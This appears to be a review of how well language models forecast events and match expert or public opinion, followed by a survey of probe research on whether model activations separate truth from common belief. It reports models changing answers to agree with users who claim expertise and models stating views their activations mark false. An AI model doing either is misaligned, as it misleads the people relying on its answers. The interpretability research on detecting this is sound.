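Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raised similar objections in *Not So Fast*. The piece also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest rate decisions only as accurately as the market. The system's explanation for at least one of its predictions was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

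A model whose forecasts are closer to the crowd's isn't always more accurate about future events. Metaculus adjusted the instructions for a GPT-4.1 bot so that its forecasts would match the crowd's more closely. In a live tournament in autumn 2025, the adjusted bot earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. The reason is uncertain, but the crowd forecasts may have been out of date.

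### Do more capable models forecast better?

Forecasting accuracy has generally risen with model capability. On ForecastBench, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Copying market forecasts doesn't explain all of the progress. On market questions, the best models without access to a market forecast improved by 0.036 points a year, compared with 0.015 points for those with access.

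Metaculus also ranked 65 of its own bots, which shared a prompt but used different models or settings. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 came first, with 11.3 points per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 with extended reasoning and 6.2 without it. Newer models didn't always score higher. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 8.5, about the same as GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and more than GPT-5.2 at its default setting. The differences between these models are within the margin of error.

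Newer models also have more recent training data, which helps them forecast, whatever their size. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions about the news fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. The best bots also gain from the software around the model, such as programs that search repeatedly and combine several forecasts. In autumn 2025, this software added 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the models. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size.

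### Simulated economists who may know the future

Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, had models play participants in a regular survey of economic forecasters, giving the models details about each participant and the economic data available at the time. The models' forecasts resembled the participants' real forecasts but were often more accurate, especially at medium and long horizons.

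Hansen and colleagues think the models extracted useful information from past human forecasts while avoiding people's biases and random errors. If so, this is another case of hyper-accuracy, and a model can learn more from forecasts than the forecasters used.

Knowledge of later events, another form of knowledge leakage, could produce the same result if any of the forecast periods came before a model's training cutoff. A model playing an economist in late 2019 may have been trained on text about the pandemic and the unemployment that followed. Limiting the prompt to data from 2019 doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

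Leakage would help most at long horizons, because people's forecasts are least accurate there. Suppose economists are typically off by 0.2 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 1.5 points one year ahead. If a model's memory moves each forecast 30% of the way to the actual figure, its errors are 0.14 and 1.05 points, an advantage of 0.06 points at the short horizon and 0.45 at the long one. Removing random errors could produce a similar pattern if individual forecasts vary more at long horizons. Forecasts for periods after the model's training cutoff would distinguish the two explanations, as in the inflation study, where the model's data ended in 2021.

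Telling a model to ignore the outcome of a past event doesn't keep that information out of its forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome and models that had no information about it. Search can also leak outcomes, because search engines sometimes misdate pages. For these reasons, the review doesn't accept tests on past events as proof that a model has matched superforecasters.

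### Agreement with expert economists

Economists' opinions allow a different test, because the most common expert answer can differ from both the truth and the public's answer. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asks a panel of leading economists whether they agree with propositions about policy, trade and finance. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these propositions to 15 models and compared the models' answers with 45,983 individual expert responses. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

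The models chose the experts' most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. The economists themselves gave that answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. Newer or larger models didn't always do better. GPT-4o matched the experts more often than GPT-5.1, and Grok 4 matched them much more often than Grok 4.1.

These scores were lowered because the models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, while the experts chose it 13.1% of the time. A more lenient measure, which also accepts the answers on either side of the most common one, gives scores between 78% and 97%. But high scores are easy to get on that measure. Among experts who gave an opinion, 82% chose "strongly agree", "agree" or "uncertain", so a program that always answered "agree" would be within one step of most of them.

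Models did worse where experts disagreed more, with an average error 0.43 points larger for each additional point in the standard deviation of the experts' votes. Models also did worse on recent propositions, but Gürdal and Torul found that about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once they accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the experts. They conclude that models rely on a clear consensus in their training text.

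Models may score lower on disputed questions simply because a narrow margin can decide which answer counts as correct. If 35% of economists agree with a proposition, 33% are uncertain and 32% disagree, "agree" is correct, but two or three different votes could change that. Even a model with excellent judgment would often miss such an answer, as the economists themselves do. Disagreement and uncertainty also explain less than a tenth of the variation in error between propositions. The lower scores therefore don't show whether a model has copied a consensus or formed its own judgment.

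Propositions from after a model's training cutoff are more useful, because the experts' votes can't have been in its training data. Gürdal and Torul tested two older models this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points just after its cutoff (p = 0.028), which suggests that it had partly relied on memorized positions. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change significantly. The estimates are uncertain, newer propositions may also be harder, and two models are too few to establish how common each pattern is.

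Even a perfect score on questions from after the training cutoff would show only that a model can predict what economists say. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the most common expert vote isn't necessarily correct. Testing whether models track the truth would require propositions that most of the panel got wrong, as shown by later evidence, and models whose training data ended before that evidence appeared.

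Two models also gave the same answer far more often than two economists did, 69.4% of the time compared with 39.1%. This is partly because the models used fewer of the options. If each group had answered at random in the same overall proportions, two models would still have agreed about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. Even allowing for this, the models agreed more than the economists, so asking several models gives less independent evidence than asking the same number of economists.

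### Choosing between two lives

The reverse test is whether a model can predict people's answers to a question that has no correct answer, before anyone has published them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave people and GPT-5.4 pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories describe a person's work, family, hobbies and death. In one, a folk musician tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death.

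The human results come from about 29,700 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 was told to answer as an adult American and chose from the same pairs before anyone had published the human results, so it can't have learned them from its training text.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

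The model had an advantage because people's answers are noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, the correlation between their two answers was 0.49. If a share e of answers is random, this correlation should be (1 − e)², which gives e = 0.30. After removing that noise, the researchers estimate that 80% of people prefer one life in an average pair and 20% prefer the other. Even a model that always gave the majority's preferred answer would reach a correlation of only about 0.38 with a random person's answers.

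GPT-5.4 came close to this limit. The researchers estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference for 86% of the pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true rate in either case could be anywhere from below 70% to 100%.

The model was less accurate about how people trade income against length of life, measured by how strongly each affected their choices. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it gave a longer life about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave a longer life more than twice as much weight as people did, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning improved its predictions of which life people would choose but made its trade-offs less like theirs.

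When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, matched people less well overall than GPT-5.4 did, while GPT-4.1 and o3 gave broadly similar results to GPT-5.4. Adding a person's age, family situation and attitudes to the prompt didn't meaningfully improve GPT-5.4's predictions, so it seems to have learned what most Americans prefer more than how particular people differ.

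The novels, obituaries and online discussions in GPT-5.4's training text contain many hints about which lives people envy or pity. The model could combine these hints to predict a majority preference that its training text never stated. A model can therefore give the typical human answer to a new question even when there is no published answer to copy.

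## Signs of truth and common belief inside the model

A model that answers 30% on the immigration item may still have learned the correct figure, 14%. We can't tell from the answer alone, so researchers have also looked for evidence in models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word. Researchers give the model statements labelled true or false, record the numbers from one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the label:

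p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of activations, which is the probe's only input, θ contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The weights define a direction, and the probe assigns a higher probability of being true to statements whose activations lie further along it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why asking a model about its beliefs isn't enough. Its reply only has to be a reasonable continuation given its training, and need not depend on the information stored in its activations. We can also infer people's beliefs from their actions. For example, someone who keeps investing in the stock market evidently expects it to rise. This is harder with a language model because it mostly produces more text.

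### A test that could separate truth from common belief

If a model's activations contain one signal for "true" and another for "widely believed", a probe could pick up either, depending on the statements used to train it. The table shows four statements about the invented country, where people overestimate the share of immigrants but correctly believe that most people own a car.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Use |
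|---|---|---|---|
| Most people own a car | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Most people are vegetarians | No | No | Training |
| About 14% of people are immigrants | Yes | No | Testing |
| About 30% of people are immigrants | No | Yes | Testing |

A probe that follows the truth and one that follows common belief give the same output on the training statements. The subtitle of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this kind of overlap "perfect aliasing". The two probes give opposite outputs on the immigration statements, so testing a trained probe on popular falsehoods and unpopular truths would show which of the two it follows.

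A second probe, trained to separate popular falsehoods from falsehoods that few people believe, would show whether the activations also contain information about common belief. If both signals exist, researchers can change one and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Early truth directions

Most early work used statements that few people would get wrong. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. Their "mass-mean" probe finds that direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

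*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset built to check whether a probe might be detecting plausible text instead of truth. The dataset contains text without factual claims, and the task is to tell likely next words from unlikely ones. This control doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting common belief, because a false sentence can be widely believed yet no more predictable than the true version.

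*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe that used activations from Llama 3 8B to classify unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. A probe that tracked common belief instead of truth could have scored about as well on such statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on statements without the word "not" failed on the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but got almost all negated ones backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

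Adding negated statements to the training data also helps, because it separates truth from a signal that matches truth only in statements without negation. Adding popular falsehoods could similarly separate truth from common belief, but researchers would have to label them correctly, which is difficult when experts share the mistake.

### A method that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same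 for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

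The loss is also zero if the probe gets every question backwards. Burns and colleagues therefore used the labels once, to choose the more accurate of the two ways of reading its output.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for their preference for one of the two options, were right 67.2% of the time. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

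The researchers also started the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in that model, the activations still contained the correct answers when the output got worse. This may be uncommon, since the full title of a more recent paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), ends with the reply "Mostly Not".

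### Why common belief satisfies the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. If h is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the loss zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

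One such property is whether most people would say yes. Most would if asked whether immigrants make up more than a quarter of the invented country's population, although the answer is no. For this question, a probe that follows common belief gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and one that follows the truth gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so both have zero loss. The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Which one training finds depends on which signal is most prominent in the activations.

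Farquhar and colleagues found that the most prominent signal inside Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was often something other than the truth. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, because many of the probes had learned to detect which word was there.

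Another version added a randomly chosen opinion of each review from a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and said that everyone agreed with her and copied her answers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is close to confusing truth with common belief, though the researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the word giving Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

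In a subtler version, the prompt left out Alice's opinion on each question and instead explained that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the method's accuracy depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally.

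Stricter logical constraints could rule out some kinds of common belief. Suppose one person accepts claims A and B, another accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Most of them accept A and most accept B, but only one in three accepts "A and B", so the majority opinions are inconsistent. The beliefs of a single consistent person would still satisfy the constraints. Farquhar and colleagues expect added constraints to fail for this reason. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

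### Signals for what other people believe

Some models represent another person's belief separately from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used false belief stories like those described earlier. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes on two models with seven billion parameters could identify both what the character believed and what a reader who knew everything would believe. The signals for the reader's belief were generally stronger.

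A model can read what a character has seen in the story itself, but it has to learn from training what the public thinks about immigration. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to the second case by testing beliefs from past eras. They trained a truth probe on 1,600 plain statements, half true and half false, then applied it to statements that historical figures such as Darwin would have accepted or rejected. One old misconception, for example, is that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

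The truth probe scored old misconceptions about as low as other falsehoods. In the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, truths that people accepted at the time scored 0.41 on average. Old misconceptions scored −1.10, slightly lower than falsehoods that people of the era would have rejected, at −0.97. Truths they would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s, scored 0.24 points below truths they accepted, a difference that could be due to chance.

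A separate probe distinguished old misconceptions from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical). Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model represents what an era would endorse separately from what is true.

The 95.2% may overstate how well the model represents past belief. Another language model wrote both sets of statements, and it was told to write superseded theories for one set and items such as invented historical events for the other. The probe could have learned to recognise those types of claim.

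A more basic problem is that hardly anyone today believes in the aether, so the experiment separates truth only from past common belief. A probe that tracked what most people now think would also have given the old misconceptions low scores. Repeating the experiment with current misconceptions, chosen from surveys in which most people get them wrong, would directly test whether the probe tracks truth or common belief.

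### What happens when the model plays a character

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether playing a character changes the truth signal. When a prompt described the character, Llama identified itself as that person every time. The truth probe's scores fell for all kinds of statement, but they fell less for old misconceptions (0.91 points) than for truths accepted in the character's era (1.61 points). This somewhat narrowed the gap in scores between the character's false beliefs and those truths.

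Further training on 300 in-character answers had little additional effect on the model's internal truth signal, as measured by a probe. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the score of old misconceptions by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths accepted at the time scored 0.86. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model defended old misconceptions 14% of the time and truths 65% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised the probe's score for misconceptions by 0.12 and the rate of defending them to 62%, so training can change a model's truth signal as well as how it talks.

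These results suggest one reason models playing ordinary people can be hyper-accurate. The model can state the character's views while its activations still mark many of them as false, and that information may affect its other answers.

### Larger models and the truth signal

The evidence on model size is indirect, because none of these studies reports a probe's accuracy on today's popular falsehoods for several sizes of one model family. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that signals for other people's beliefs become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning.

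If the signals for truth and common belief both become clearer in larger models, size alone doesn't determine which one the answers will follow. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were better at predicting what a character with a false belief would do, but worse when the character's belief was true. Part of their improvement may therefore come from a tendency to answer as if the character is mistaken.

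In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on a related problem, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested whether the probes could distinguish these changed answers from answers the model had kept. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random kept answer above a random changed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

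| Llama model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Post-training made much more difference than size. But a probe trained on all types of statement, including these answers, did well on all of them. The low scores therefore mean that the ordinary truth probes had found a different direction, not that the information was missing.

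Ying and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the cosine similarity of −0.003 in the study of past beliefs. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, but ordinary cosine similarity counts all directions equally. It explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on a new type of statement, while a version that adjusts for the uneven variation in activations explained 98%. The truth probe's low scores for old misconceptions are better evidence that the signals are separate.

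### Changing the signal and watching the answer

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether a signal affects the answer, researchers use steering, which shifts the model's activations along the corresponding direction.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on facts such as which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, multiplied it by three and added the result to the activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

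Ying and colleagues found that steering along a direction specific to one type of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along a general direction, which separated true from false statements across all types, made its performance slightly worse. The signal that works best as a general truth detector may therefore play little part in producing the model's answers.

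A useful experiment for the immigration item would steer the model's "widely believed" signal while leaving its "true" signal alone, but none of these studies did this. If the answer moved from 14% toward 30%, common belief would be one of its causes. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model had copied the 14% from a census table or worked it out from other figures.

### What the probe's "true" means

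The truth signal may come from what most of the training text says. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random, and defined the correct answer as the one that appeared most often. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and a signal separating true from false pairs appeared after about 7,500. The signal helped the models predict text, because if the first fact was false, the second probably was too.

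Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a collection of news articles, two statements about events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But under this account, the signal need not follow the truth where most writers are wrong. If nearly every passage wrongly gave the immigrant share as 30%, the signal could mark 30% as true.

Training a model on false claims can make them look true to a truth probe. Slocum and colleagues applied such probes to a model they had trained on invented claims. For all but the most implausible claims, the model's activations mostly looked more like those for known truths than those for known falsehoods.

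A probe is therefore most informative when it disagrees with the model's answer. If a model answers 30% but a well-tested probe marks 14% as true and 30% as false, the model has probably learned the correct figure and is repeating the common one. If the probe marks 30% as true, the model may have learned the public's mistake as a fact, or the probe may be detecting common belief. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), the probe's signal predicted when models would retract an answer but could differ from whether the answer was correct, which supports reading the signal as a measure of what the model treats as true.

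Slocum and colleagues also searched the activations for any direction that marked the invented claims as false and real facts as true. They found one for most claims, so the activations usually retained some difference between invented claims and real facts. The search required knowing in advance which claims were false.
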